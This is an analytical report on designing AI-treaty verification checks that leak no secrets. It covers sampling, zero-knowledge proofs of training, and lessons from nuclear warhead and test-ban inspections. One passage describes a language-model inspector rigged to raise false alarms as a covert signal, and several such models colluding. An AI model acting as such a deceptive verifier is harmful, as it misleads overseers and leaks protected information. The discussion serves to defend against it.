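Suppose a compliant run used 8 × 10^23 operations. The check then fails whenever the chosen steps average more than 1.25 times the run's average operations per step. The inspector can ask about early, middle and late steps in turn to find out when the developer increased the amount of data per step, which is part of the training method. Random selection would prevent this targeting, but a run close to the cap might still fail by chance, more often if its steps varied a lot. The best fix is to count every step, since adding up the whole log takes little computing.

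Sampling is much safer when the program tests whether records are genuine. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor picks a training step, an intermediate result and a set of positions within it, and the developer must prove that the recorded numbers follow from the agreed calculation. An honest developer passes whatever the auditor picks, so the auditor cannot use the choice to learn about the model. If an error affects at least 1 per cent of positions, the chance that a random sample of 4,605 positions misses it is about 10^-20.

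The same design also covers claims about the training data. A public classifier examines sampled entries, and the proof shows that the flagged share is below a limit. Here the verdict does depend on what the sample contains. An inspector who could choose the entries might pick those from one week of training and learn what the developer used then, even if the flagged share of the whole data set was well within the limit.

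A request for the value at a particular position can hide a question about the model's size. A layer's output has a number at position 8,193 only if the model is wider than 8,192, and layer 81 exists only if the model has at least 81 layers. If the program returns an error for positions that don't exist, the inspector can use these errors to find the model's width and depth. To avoid this, the inspector should supply only a random number, chosen after the developer has committed to the records. Inside the evaluation environment, the program can then convert that number into a valid position, for example by dividing it by the width and using the remainder.

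### Outcomes other than pass and fail

An inspector can also attach a question to an outcome that seems to be purely technical:

```
    if log.experts > 256:
        return UNSURE      # unusual architecture
```

Agentic Witnessing has four possible answers, so each answer could release up to two bits. Other designs return more. Cankaya describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's model Claude. It reads measurements such as power use and temperature, and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that led to the verdict. A confidence level given as a whole number from 0 to 100 could alone carry up to 6.7 bits.

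Merging "unsure" and "error" into "fail" would reduce the number of outcomes but would not remove the hidden question, because a compliant model with 384 experts would now fail. The program has to handle every model that the treaty allows, so the reviewer should trace each technical outcome to its causes, just as they would for a pass. Some causes are easy to overlook. For example, if a programmer reserves memory for rows of 8,192 numbers, a wider model may crash the program, and the inspector could plausibly call this an ordinary limitation.

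### Prompts to a language-model inspector

For some rules, the verification code has to include a language model, and part of the program is then a prompt in ordinary language. An inspector might propose this one:

> Answer True if the training run complied with the compute cap. Answer False if it did not, or if the records show methods that make the cap less effective.

Although the last clause sounds like enforcement, it could flag methods that don't break the compute cap. More efficient training makes any cap less effective, so the language model might answer False because the developer had found a better optimiser or trained on another model's outputs. Vague words in a prompt, such as "suspicious" or "unusual", carry the same risk because the language model has to decide what counts.

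The prompt should contain as little as possible. Ordinary code should do all the counting, and the language model should receive only the files it needs. A language model judging whether someone used a finished model for fraud needs the conversations but not the architecture file, and it can't reveal facts it never reads. The question left in the prompt should name the forbidden conduct and tell the language model to ignore everything else, though nobody can be sure it will do so.

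The parties can also add a stage that compares each prompt with the published rule before the program touches any confidential data. Another language model would probably have to make the comparison, and it could overlook a cleverly worded clause. The parties should therefore test the prompt on pairs of invented records that both comply but differ in one protected fact. If both records get the same answer in all of 300 random pairs, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such pairs would get different answers. This test gives little assurance about records unlike the invented ones, and real training records may be very different.

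### False alarms as a signal

If both parties can download the weights of the language model, they can test identical copies before an inspection. But the inspected party can then also search privately for inputs that fool the model. Keeping the weights secret makes this harder, but the inspector may then be the only party that trusts the model.

Such a model could use a false alarm as a signal. It reports a violation whenever it finds a certain training technique, and otherwise reports none. The developer appeals and shows that there was no violation, but by then the inspector knows that the developer uses the technique.

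A single alarm can be very informative. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer uses the technique, and an honest mistake would cause an alarm in 1 per cent of inspections. After an alarm, the inspector can be 99 per cent sure that the developer uses the technique. If there is no alarm, the inspector can be sure that it doesn't.

One reply is that this leaks only a few bits, which the parties might accept for the sake of verification. Accepting the leak is reasonable for weights, but not for a valuable yes-or-no fact about the training method, which a single bit can reveal. Another proposal is for five companies in five countries to each build a model and for only the majority verdict to be released. At least three of the five would then have to collude to raise an alarm by themselves.

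This weakens the signal considerably but doesn't remove it. Suppose two of the five models are corrupt and each honest model makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the developer uses the technique, the corrupt models vote "fail", and one honest mistake is enough for a majority, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. If the developer doesn't use it, the corrupt models vote "pass", and a "fail" majority requires all three honest models to be wrong, which happens once in a million inspections. Alarms would be rare, but an inspector who saw one could be almost certain that the developer uses the technique.

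The parties also have to keep the individual votes secret, since even the tally alone has six possible results instead of two. Voting also doesn't protect against a bad prompt, because all five models would receive the clause about making the cap less effective, and if they were honest, they could all answer it faithfully.

### What automated analysis can prove

For ordinary code, automated analysis can give guarantees that testing can't. Sabelfeld and Myers prove that every program their automated check accepts satisfies delimited release, whatever data the program receives. The check's main rule is that a program may not change a variable before using it in a permitted release. This rule catches both the salary attack and the wallet loop. Myers and colleagues prove a similar result for robust declassification, using a check that rejects any release an attacker's data or code could influence.

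These checks are deliberately cautious, so they also reject some safe programs. For example, a program might be allowed to release a secret number in full but first replace it with 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd. The program then reveals less than it is allowed to, but Sabelfeld and Myers's rule rejects it for changing the number. The honest compute check changes `total` on every pass through its loop, so it would also fail until someone rewrote it with the whole sum inside the permitted release, which is worth the effort for a short treaty check.

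Both definitions compare only runs that finish, so they would allow a program that gives the right verdict for narrow models but loops forever if the model's width is above 8,192. An inspector who never received a verdict would then know that the width is above 8,192. The reviewer therefore needs a separate proof that the program finishes for every possible log.

How much a computer can check also depends on the definition of secure information flow. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, by Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, examines four definitions for systems with a finite number of states. A computer can check three of them efficiently, but no algorithm can decide the fourth in every case.

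The size of real verification code is a greater obstacle. The proofs by Sabelfeld and Myers, and by Myers and colleagues, cover a small language with little more than assignments, conditions and loops, while real verification code also relies on mathematical libraries, a compiler and processor drivers. Cankaya considers formal verification feasible only for very minimal systems, such as a hardware gatekeeper described in 3,543 lines of code. Such a gatekeeper could guarantee that only one bit leaves the evaluation environment, but it could not detect whether that bit depended on compute or on width.

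The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues makes this code easier to review because it uses one public program to check the training of different models, with each model's architecture as a private input. Reviewers could spend months on that program instead of starting again for each inspection. So far the design covers only the first phase of training, and only models that use all their parameters for every token, which excludes mixture-of-experts models.

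Automated analysis can prove very little about code that uses a language model. An analyst can treat the model as a single operation whose answer may depend on anything in its input, and then prove which files reach it and how many different answers it can give, but nobody can yet prove which fact in those files will decide the answer.

### What human reviewers miss

Inspectors have had the chance to exploit verification software before. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the mathematician Gustavus Simmons examined a computer-based system for checking compliance with an arms treaty and found that inspectors could manipulate its program to secretly transmit missile locations.

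The 2015 Underhanded C Contest shows how hard it can be to find such a trick by reading. The organisers asked programmers to write software for a nuclear treaty that would compare a warhead's radiation with a reference pattern and report whether they matched. The program had to look innocent in a code review but give false results. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports over 40 entries, all of high quality. In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson presents the winning program and explains that entrants also had to be able to pass off the hidden behaviour as a bug.

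His program had just 66 lines in three files. The type name `float_t` had different meanings in two of the files, so one file stored the measurements as eight-byte numbers while a function in the other read them as four-byte numbers. As The Register (2016) explains, the function split each measurement into two meaningless numbers and processed only the first half of the data. A country could pass off a warhead containing very little fissile material as genuine by adding a harmless substance that produced the right false pattern.

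The contest was about helping the inspected party cheat, but an inspector could use the same kind of mistake to make a verdict depend on the width. Neither file looks wrong alone, so reviewers who divide a program among themselves are likely to miss the problem. A programming language that compares types across files would have rejected this trick. Reviewers should also examine the compiled program, because the compiler determines what a name like `float_t` means.

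A stronger defence is for each side to write its own program from the agreed formula. This suits the evaluation environment, where Cankaya already wants the clusters to share as little code as possible and to release an output only if their results match. If the inspector's program contained a hidden width condition and the inspected party's didn't, the two would give different results for a compliant model that was too wide, and the environment would release no verdict. The inspector could still learn something from the mismatch, but the inspected party would know which model caused it and could compare the two programs line by line.

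## How to choose the properties and thresholds a treaty may test

Two programs written independently from the same formula will agree even if the formula tests more than the treaty needs. The parties therefore have to decide which properties of a model a check may test and what thresholds it may use. Nobody has yet done this for AI, but nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar choice since the 1980s, so that inspectors could confirm that an object was a warhead without learning how to build one.

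### Testing a warhead by its attributes

If a treaty limits the number of warheads, a state could cheat by dismantling fakes and keeping the real ones. Radiation detectors can tell the two apart, but their readings also reveal the warhead's design. In the attribute method, detectors behind an information barrier measure several properties of the object, and a computer compares each property with an unclassified threshold that both sides have agreed on (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999, *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*). The inspector sees only a green or red light for each property.

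Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, compares identifying an object by its attributes to calling something a duck if it looks, walks and quacks like one. In his view, a good attribute helps separate the objects a treaty covers from those it doesn't, and inspectors can measure it in a reasonable time. The measurement should expose as little else as possible. The parties must also be able to negotiate about the attribute, which is difficult if its existence is classified.

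The Trilateral Initiative, a programme run by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002, chose three attributes for plutonium from weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists them: the object contains plutonium, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and its plutonium mass is above an agreed threshold. Plutonium-240 builds up as fuel stays in a reactor, so a low ratio suggests that the plutonium was made for weapons.

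By 2001 the parties still had no mass threshold, and Langner and colleagues expected it to vary with the inventory. A Russian-built system later used 2 kilograms, according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. But fitting the threshold to each inventory could reveal something about its contents. If a state asked for a threshold of 2 kilograms at one store and 3 at another, the inspector could guess that the first store held some lighter objects.

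### The Los Alamos demonstration

On 16 August 2000, American scientists showed an attribute system to Russian officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The United States was supporting the construction of a store for up to 34 tons of plutonium at Mayak in Russia, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. Russia considered its mass and isotopic composition classified, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*. The system tested six attributes:

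| Attribute | Green light if |
|---|---|
| Plutonium present | characteristic gamma-ray peaks stand out from the background by five standard deviations |
| Isotopic ratio | plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 |
| Mass | there are more than 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | the last chemical separation was before 1 January 1997 |
| Symmetry | readings from eight groups of detectors around the object all lie within 15 per cent of their average |
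| No oxide | either of two signs of oxide, excess neutrons and a gamma-ray peak from oxygen, is missing |

The scientists started with two unclassified objects and let the Russians see the full data. Johnson's *Sources and Thresholds for the United States Demonstration* describes the first as five plutonium plates of about 25 grams each, arranged like a lopsided dumbbell. The plates were too light and too asymmetrical to pass, and they contained too much plutonium-240, although random error would let them pass the isotopic test about 2 per cent of the time. The second object was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. The scientists then switched to secure mode, in which only the lights were visible, and measured the plutonium core of a real weapon, which had all six attributes. Finally, the Russians chose to have the oxide measured again in secure mode, to show that the lights gave the same results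 as before.

The Russians learned nothing new from a green light on the mass test, because the United States had already declassified the fact that every American weapon core containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. The isotopic threshold needed more care because Russia considered its definition of weapons-grade plutonium sensitive, though the American definition was public. The designers therefore chose a ratio that referred to neither. Johnson notes that 0.1 is far from both the American weapons-grade range and the ratio of about 0.25 typical of plutonium from power reactors. A 10 per cent measurement error would therefore rarely change the result.

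The system was never used at Mayak. Russia decided to convert the plutonium into unclassified forms before storing it, and Yan and Glaser write that nobody can now verify whether it came from warheads.

### When the threshold is itself a secret

The United States needed a separate decision before researchers could use the same number for uranium. In *Declassification Determination*, Eckroade ruled for the Department of Energy that warhead verification research could use a threshold of 500 grams of uranium-235. He found that publishing the threshold would not pose an undue risk to national security, but added that measurements of real weapon components would remain classified. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*, dates the ruling to 21 October 2013.

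A threshold can be sensitive even if nobody measures anything. Designers choose thresholds that real weapons will pass, so an official figure of 500 grams suggests that real components contain more. According to FAS, the department considers factors including whether a fact is already widely known and whether it would help an adversary build weapons or counter American ones before declassifying it. The 2013 ruling covered only research, so a treaty would presumably need another decision.

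A state negotiating an AI treaty could follow the same procedure by clearing each property and threshold before its negotiators mention it. It would have to consult the developers, because they know which numbers would reveal secrets.

### Comparing with a reference instead

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian object in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2018) that even the list of attributes may be sensitive, because the attributes have to describe real warheads. They add that the list may be incomplete, in which case a fake with all the listed attributes would pass.

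Adding more attributes doesn't necessarily help. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) point out in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* that warhead designs vary so much that a range wide enough to cover them all could also include objects that aren't weapons. The dimensions of a weapon's components would be good evidence, but any range narrow enough to be useful would be classified, so the parties couldn't discuss it.

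Instead, an inspector can compare each object with a trusted reference, called a template. The parties then need to agree only on how to compare them, and the reference values stay behind the information barrier. This allows a much closer match than any range the parties could negotiate. A template can also be very small. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that identifies plutonium weapon cores from just 16 numbers.

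The difficulty is making sure the reference is genuine. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that the inspector visit a launch site unannounced and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty. A state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Both sides would then have to guard the reference, or the data from it, until the next inspection.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested a template comparison using a circuit of about 500 simple electronic components and no software. They sent pulses of neutrons through an object and counted those that reached a detector. Slower neutrons arrive later, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular speeds, so fewer neutrons arrive at the corresponding times. The circuit counted neutrons in only two time windows, one from 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse,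 where uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and one from 95 to 105 microseconds, where it doesn't. The more uranium-235 an object contains, the lower the ratio of the first count to the second.

A foil of highly enriched uranium represented the genuine warhead, and a plate of depleted uranium represented the fake. Their ratios were 0.372 and 0.482, a difference of six standard deviations. The inspector sees the counts and not just a pass or fail, so the owner also places a uranium sheet of secret thickness in the beam to prevent the inspector from working out how much uranium the object contains. The team has not yet tested plutonium, or a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape.

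Kowitt and colleagues want negotiators to fix the windows in advance, and one of their own tests shows why. They moved a narrow window step by step across the gap that a tungsten plate leaves in the arrival times, and the counts reproduced the shape seen in a full digital recording. An inspector who could adjust the window between measurements could therefore reconstruct much of the data that the circuit is supposed to withhold, even though each measurement reveals only a count.

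Templates work well for a rule that a data centre may run only approved models. The verification code can compare a hash of each model's weights with the hashes of the approved ones. Copies of a model are identical, unlike warheads of the same type, and nobody can work out a model's billions of weights from its hash. But a new training run has no reference to match, and even a little extra training changes the hash, so checks on training runs have to use attributes.

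### Measuring what the inspector would learn

When choosing between possible checks, a developer needs to compare how much each would reveal. Macdonald and Kemp, who divided an inspector's learning into natural and corrective parts, based both on a measure of how much more accurate the inspector's beliefs become. Suppose the inspector gives the true value of a secret a probability of p₀ before a measurement and p₁ afterwards. The inspector has then learned

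log₂(p₁ / p₀) bits.

If the probability the inspector assigns to the true answer rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the inspector has learned two bits. If it falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the result is minus one bit, because the measurement misled the inspector.

The more common approach measures how much the inspector's uncertainty falls, so an inspector who becomes sure of a wrong answer counts as having learned a lot. Macdonald and Kemp compared it with their own measure by simulating up to 100 measurements on each of 10,000 warheads. Their measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the accuracy of the inspector's estimates, against 0.45 for the common one. When they disguised the measurements with a secret random number, the inspector's estimates settled on a wrong value. Their measure fell in almost all of these cases, while the common one kept rising.

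To apply this to thresholds, suppose a treaty requires extra reports on models above a certain size, and a developer has a secret model with one trillion parameters. The inspector believes the size is between 0.5 and 4 trillion, with each doubling equally likely. If the threshold is 2 trillion, the inspector sees a two-thirds chance that the verdict will be "below", so that verdict gives the inspector 0.6 bits of information. If the threshold is 1.1 trillion, the same verdict gives 1.4 bits, because it leaves a much narrower range. If the threshold is 100 billion, the verdict gives no information, because the inspector already knows the model is larger, but many more developers would have to file reports.

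A developer has to repeat this calculation for every secret a check might affect and decide how much each secret matters. Macdonald and Kemp suggest giving each secret a weight, which the developer should probably keep from the inspector because the weights are sensitive too. Their measure covers only privacy, so it can't show how much privacy is worth giving up for better detection. They were still working on a matching measure of how well an inspection catches fakes.

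### Working rules for an AI treaty

**Each property should follow from the obligation it checks.** At Los Alamos, the age threshold for plutonium was 1 January 1997 because a US-Russian agreement had set aside all plutonium that the two countries' reactors produced from that date on. Only plutonium separated before then could have come from a weapon. Both sides could check the reason for the date, and the date revealed nothing about weapon design.

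By contrast, suppose a treaty limits models to 70 billion parameters, and an inspector proposes to test whether the width is at most 8,192, because wide models tend to be large. By the rule of thumb that a model has 12 × depth × width² parameters, one with 36 layers and a width of 12,288 has about 65 billion, so it obeys the limit but fails the check. A model with 96 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 77 billion, so it breaks the limit but passes. The check reveals secret information about the model's width without enforcing the limit. The verification code should instead count the parameters and compare the total with 70 billion.

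**Quantities that are already public are preferable.** A cap written into a published treaty reveals nothing when it appears in a program. If a check needs some other number, the parties can take it from models with published weights. The number's origin matters as well as its size. If a developer proposes a limit of 384 experts because its own unreleased model has 384, the treaty will contain a secret before any inspection begins.

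**Thresholds should be far from plausible real values.** For example, if the widest plausible model has a width of 32,768, a program that reserves memory for widths up to 65,536 will never crash because of a model's width.

This last rule conflicts with a compute cap. Developers who want the best model they can legally build will train right up to the cap, so many real values will be close to it. This closeness matters only if the count has random errors, in which case the parties have to choose how much cheating to tolerate.

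### What a loose threshold costs

Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, warn that objects other than warheads can pass a test if its threshold is too far from the real values. The United States has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium could, hypothetically, be enough for one nuclear explosive. With a threshold of 500 grams, a state could divide that amount into seven fakes that would each pass the mass test. With a threshold of 2 kilograms, the same plutonium would be enough for only one. A state would need much more plutonium for each fake under the stricter threshold, but the inspector would also learn more about real weapons.

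An AI treaty would face the same choice if it measured compute indirectly. Suppose the inspector can count only the hours that chips are in use, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. A developer whose software uses 40 per cent of that capacity reaches a cap of 10^24 operations in about 700,000 chip-hours, and one whose software uses 10 per cent reaches it in about 2.8 million. If the threshold is 2.8 million hours, both can train up to the cap, but the efficient developer can use four times the permitted compute without failing the check. If the threshold is 700,000 hours, some compliant runs will fail, and the verdicts will reveal which developers have inefficient software.

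Counting operations directly avoids most of this drawback. If the count has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the parties can set the check's threshold slightly above the legal cap. The table shows some options, with compute given as multiples of the cap.

| Check fails above | Chance that a run exactly at the cap fails | Size of run that the check catches 95 per cent of the time |
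|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 1.03 |
| 1.02 | 16% | 1.05 |
| 1.04 | 2.3% | 1.08 |
| 1.06 | 0.13% | 1.10 |

With a threshold of 1.06, a developer might exceed the cap by a few per cent without being caught, which probably makes little difference to what a model can do. But honest developers would rarely be falsely accused, and the inspector would learn very little about how close a run came to the cap. If the inspector measured a run exactly at the cap 100 times, the chance of seeing even one failure would be only one in eight.

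Johnson writes that choosing between false accusations and missed violations involves difficult political and practical trade-offs, which the parties have to settle case by case. They should decide openly how much margin to leave between the legal cap and the check's threshold, and write both into the agreement as separate numbers. Otherwise, an inspector could later argue that the check was too lenient, call for a lower threshold, and use it to tell compliant runs apart.

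A treaty could also combine several loose tests, as at Los Alamos, where a fake would have needed all six attributes to pass. Tests of a training run could combine chip-hours, electricity use and the operation count. But a cheat who knows all the tests can plan for them together, and each added test can reveal more information.

### What bargaining gives away

Objections during treaty talks can reveal secrets before any check exists, just as objections in a code review can. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a proposed threshold is close to the other side's real value. If the other side would object 90 per cent of the time when the threshold is close and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, an objection raises that chance to about 33 per cent. The inspector would learn nothing from an objection if the other side were equally likely to object in both cases.

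A state can also propose a rule mainly to learn whether the other side could accept it. It might, for example, propose a ban on training runs that devote more than 30 per cent of their compute to reinforcement learning. A refusal would suggest that the other side's developers exceed that share or plan to. If the other side agreed, the same-verdict test would no longer rule out a check of that share. The other side should therefore ask what danger the limit is meant to prevent. If the concern is that reinforcement learning produces dangerous abilities, the treaty could test finished models for those abilities without restricting how they are trained.

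Each side can reduce these leaks by deciding which properties and thresholds it will accept before it hears the other's proposals. Specialists who know the developers' secrets can list the acceptable tests, and negotiators who don't know the secrets can handle the talks. The negotiators can then reject anything that isn't on the list without knowing whether it is close to a real value. The list still reveals some information, but only once, and the specialists can choose round numbers that fit many possible models. The negotiators must not go back to the specialists after each proposal, because every new answer could give the other side a clue.

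The parties can also use stand-ins to develop checks. Yan and Glaser describe how British and Norwegian researchers built a mock bomb with radioactive cobalt and sodium in place of plutonium, so that they could work on an information barrier without discussing sensitive materials. For AI, models with published weights would make much better stand-ins. Negotiators could discuss how a check handles the 384 experts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without mentioning anyone's secret model, though they would still have to make up the training records.

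### Where warheads and models differ

Warhead treaties and AI treaties use thresholds for different purposes. In a warhead treaty, a threshold such as 500 grams of plutonium is a sign that the object is a weapon, not something the treaty requires, so it has to be vague enough to protect the design. In an AI treaty, a compute cap can be the obligation itself, so the parties can safely test it exactly. Choosing what to test is therefore easier for AI, as long as the treaty limits something that verification code can count. It becomes as hard as for warheads when the rule concerns something vague, such as whether a model is dangerous, and the parties have to look for measurable signs of it.

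Physics also limits what a nuclear inspector can test. Weapons plutonium contains gallium, and the Los Alamos designers wanted to test for it, but they dropped the idea because their detectors couldn't find a clear signal. Verification code with access to the weights and training records can test almost anything in them, so the parties have to rule out many tests by agreement instead of relying on physical limits.

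Responsibility for secrets is less clear in AI than in nuclear weapons. An American law sets out how officials may declassify nuclear weapons information, but an AI model's architecture is usually a company's trade secret. A government might accept a threshold that doesn't harm national security but reveals something useful to a foreign competitor of one of its developers. If a country has several developers, a threshold that protects one developer's secrets may also reveal those of another.

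The nuclear evidence is also weaker than its long history suggests. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an arms control agreement with another state. The attribute systems have worked in demonstrations with cooperative visitors, but there is little evidence of how they would fare against an inspector trying to extract secrets.

Finally, AI models change much faster than warheads. A threshold that is far above every plausible model today may be in the middle of the range in two years, and each renegotiation gives the parties another chance to learn from each other's objections. For technical limits, they could avoid renegotiating by agreeing on a formula instead of a number. For example, the maximum width a program accepts could be four times the largest width among models with published weights. Anyone could calculate the new limit,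 and no developer would have to say whether the old one had become too small.

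## How to fix the checks before inspections begin

When the parties agree to test compute against a cap of 10^24 operations, they fix the property and the threshold. An inspector could still vary five other things: the code, the run-time parameters, the choice of samples, the possible outputs and how often the check runs. Leaving any of these open lets the inspector test for something else. Even fixing all seven isn't enough, because eight checks on the binary digits of a width would reveal that width even if the parties had agreed on every check in advance. The same-verdict test shows whether a check is fair, and fixing the check in advance ensures that the inspector runs the version that passed.

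### A neutron count under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. Missiles also carry non-nuclear objects, such as ballast and devices that help warheads get past defences. These did not count towards the limit, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains, so the inspected side needed a way to show that an object wasn't a warhead. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure:

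1. An escort from the inspected side measures the background neutrons twice, at least 50 metres from the missile. The average, B, must be below 450 counts unless the parties agree otherwise.
2. The parties calculate a comparison number, B + 4√B, and round it up.
3. The inspectors choose a point on the object and a position for the detector, between 7 centimetres and 2 metres away. The escort places the detector there and takes two measurements.
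4. If their average is no higher than the comparison number, the object counts as non-nuclear. The inspectors record the result either way.

For example, if the background is 100 counts, the comparison number is 140. If the counts vary only at random, 140 is about four standard deviations above the background, so a non-nuclear object would exceed it roughly once in 30,000 tests.

Each side could make ten inspections of this type a year and choose one missile each time, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). Together, these rules cover all seven things that the parties to an AI treaty would have to fix:

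| What to fix | New START's rule |
|---|---|
| Property | whether an object emits more neutrons than the background |
| Threshold | B + 4√B |
| Code | detectors of listed types, used in a set order of steps |
| Run-time parameters | counting time and distance, within set ranges |
| Sampling rule | inspectors choose the missile, the object and the point |
| Outputs | the average counts, the comparison number and a sketch of the object |
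| Frequency | at most ten inspections a year |

The inspectors see the actual counts, not just a pass or fail. This is harmless if the inspected side has declared the object honestly, because any object that emits no neutrons gives roughly the background count, whatever its design.

For the same reason, the treaty could safely leave some parameters open. When the inspecting side supplies the detectors, it chooses a counting time between 5 and 150 seconds. A longer count makes the test stricter. If the background rises from 100 counts to 400, for example, an object can exceed it by only 20 per cent, instead of 40, and still pass. But no counting time makes one non-nuclear object look different from another. An AI treaty can likewise let the inspector choose any parameter that cannot change the result for a compliant model.

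The inspecting side needs the other side's agreement to replace its equipment, and the procedure depends on how much the new equipment differs. For an identical item, the inspecting side sends a list with its notice of inspection. If the new item has a matching purpose and characteristics, the parties agree on it through diplomatic channels before it enters the country. If the purpose or characteristics differ, the decision goes to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body. The inspected side may also take the detectors partly apart and impound any equipment that could do something unrelated to the inspection.

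These rules no longer apply. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* reports that the parties extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the extension has now ended.

### Seventeen isotopes under the test-ban treaty

Inspectors looking for evidence of a secret nuclear test need a more revealing instrument than a neutron counter. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive isotopes, which a detector can identify by the characteristic energies of their gamma rays. But the full gamma-ray spectrum could also reveal unrelated materials at a military or industrial site.

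The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and its protocol (CTBTO, 2023) limit inspectors in two ways. Inspectors may use only the listed techniques, which include gamma-ray measurement, and must not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the inspection. The inspected state may also restrict radiation measurements to determining whether the relevant types and energies of radiation are present. *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections* recommends calling this "measurement restriction" instead of the older term "blinding".

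Idaho National Laboratory's *OSIRIS Validation and Verification Report* describes an instrument that applies such a restriction. Its software shows inspectors results for only 17 isotopes, all fission products relevant to the treaty. Even if it reported each isotope only as present or absent, one measurement could have 2^17, or about 131,000, possible results. The list is still acceptable because every isotope on it is relevant to whether an explosion took place.

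An AI evaluation environment is more like OSIRIS than like a neutron counter. The counter can't record a gamma-ray spectrum, while OSIRIS relies on software to hide most of what it measures. Verification code also has to read information it may not reveal, such as the model's width, which it needs to count operations. A developer can reduce the risk of exposing secrets by supplying only the parts of the log that the check uses.

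Test-ban inspectors may revise their plan during an inspection, but they can use only the listed techniques, and adding one would require amending the treaty. The inspected state has the final say on access, but if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. The protocol also controls when inspectors may use each technique. They can measure gamma rays from the start, but they can use ground-penetrating radar only after the inspection is approved to continue, and they can drill only with approval from the treaty's Executive Council. An AI treaty could similarly hold back the most revealing checks until simpler ones gave cause for concern.

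The protocol's rules on gamma-ray measurement don't name any isotopes, so the parties could still argue about which ones are relevant. They would do better to list the relevant isotopes in an annex. No state has yet relied on these rules in a real inspection, because the treaty is not in force. *A new look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* notes that on-site inspections are possible only after the treaty enters into force.

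### Limits committed before training

In the zero-knowledge scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a developer commits to limits before training begins and later proves that it kept to them:

1. The developer publishes a hash that covers its private description of the architecture, the training data, the initial weights and a list of claims. The claims can include a maximum number of operations, a maximum number of steps, the type of training and the filter for the data.
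2. The auditor picks random entries from the training data. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the private description, which ties the description to real hardware.
3. The auditor chooses a random seed and commits to it without revealing it.
4. During training, the developer publishes hashes of its intermediate results, while a device on the network records hashes of the traffic between its machines.
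5. The auditor signs the finished chain of hashes and then reveals the seed. A public formula turns the seed into a list of steps, layers and positions for the developer to prove.
6. Each proof adds the step's operations to the running total and shows that the total is still within the limit.

If F(t) is the total after step t and f(t) is the number of operations in that step, each proof shows that

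F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t) and F(t) ≤ F_max.

The limit applies at every step, and the extra addition and comparison add almost no computation. But proving a whole training step for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors, so the developer would prove only a sample. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about once in 23,000 audits. A single false step would probably go undetected, but a developer is unlikely to gain much from one.

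Hiding extra compute is harder than hiding a false step. A model wider than the developer declared wouldn't match the committed weights, and extra steps would show up in the network traffic. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it had committed to, checking seven random inputs would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing it.

The limits are public, so a developer can reveal a secret by declaring them. Suppose it plans to use 6 × 10^23 operations over 500,000 steps and declares both numbers as its limits. An inspector can divide them to get 1.2 × 10^18 operations per step. If each step uses four million tokens, the model has about 50 billion parameters. Keeping the running total private would then achieve little, because the declared limits already reveal the same information.

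The developer should instead declare the treaty's cap of 10^24 operations. The number of steps is still public in this design, but the inspector could calculate only an upper limit of about 83 billion parameters. The developer should also leave out any claim that the treaty doesn't require. Declaring that a run includes no reinforcement learning, for instance, would reveal information that isn't needed to check a compute cap.

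Publishing the program can also disclose secrets. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a published program usually reveals the architecture and the training process, and the training process is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep both in the private input.

Their scheme is still a blueprint. In June 2026 they estimated that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they listed 13 open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change. Nobody had yet proved it in zero knowledge for a full language model using the floating-point arithmetic that processors perform.

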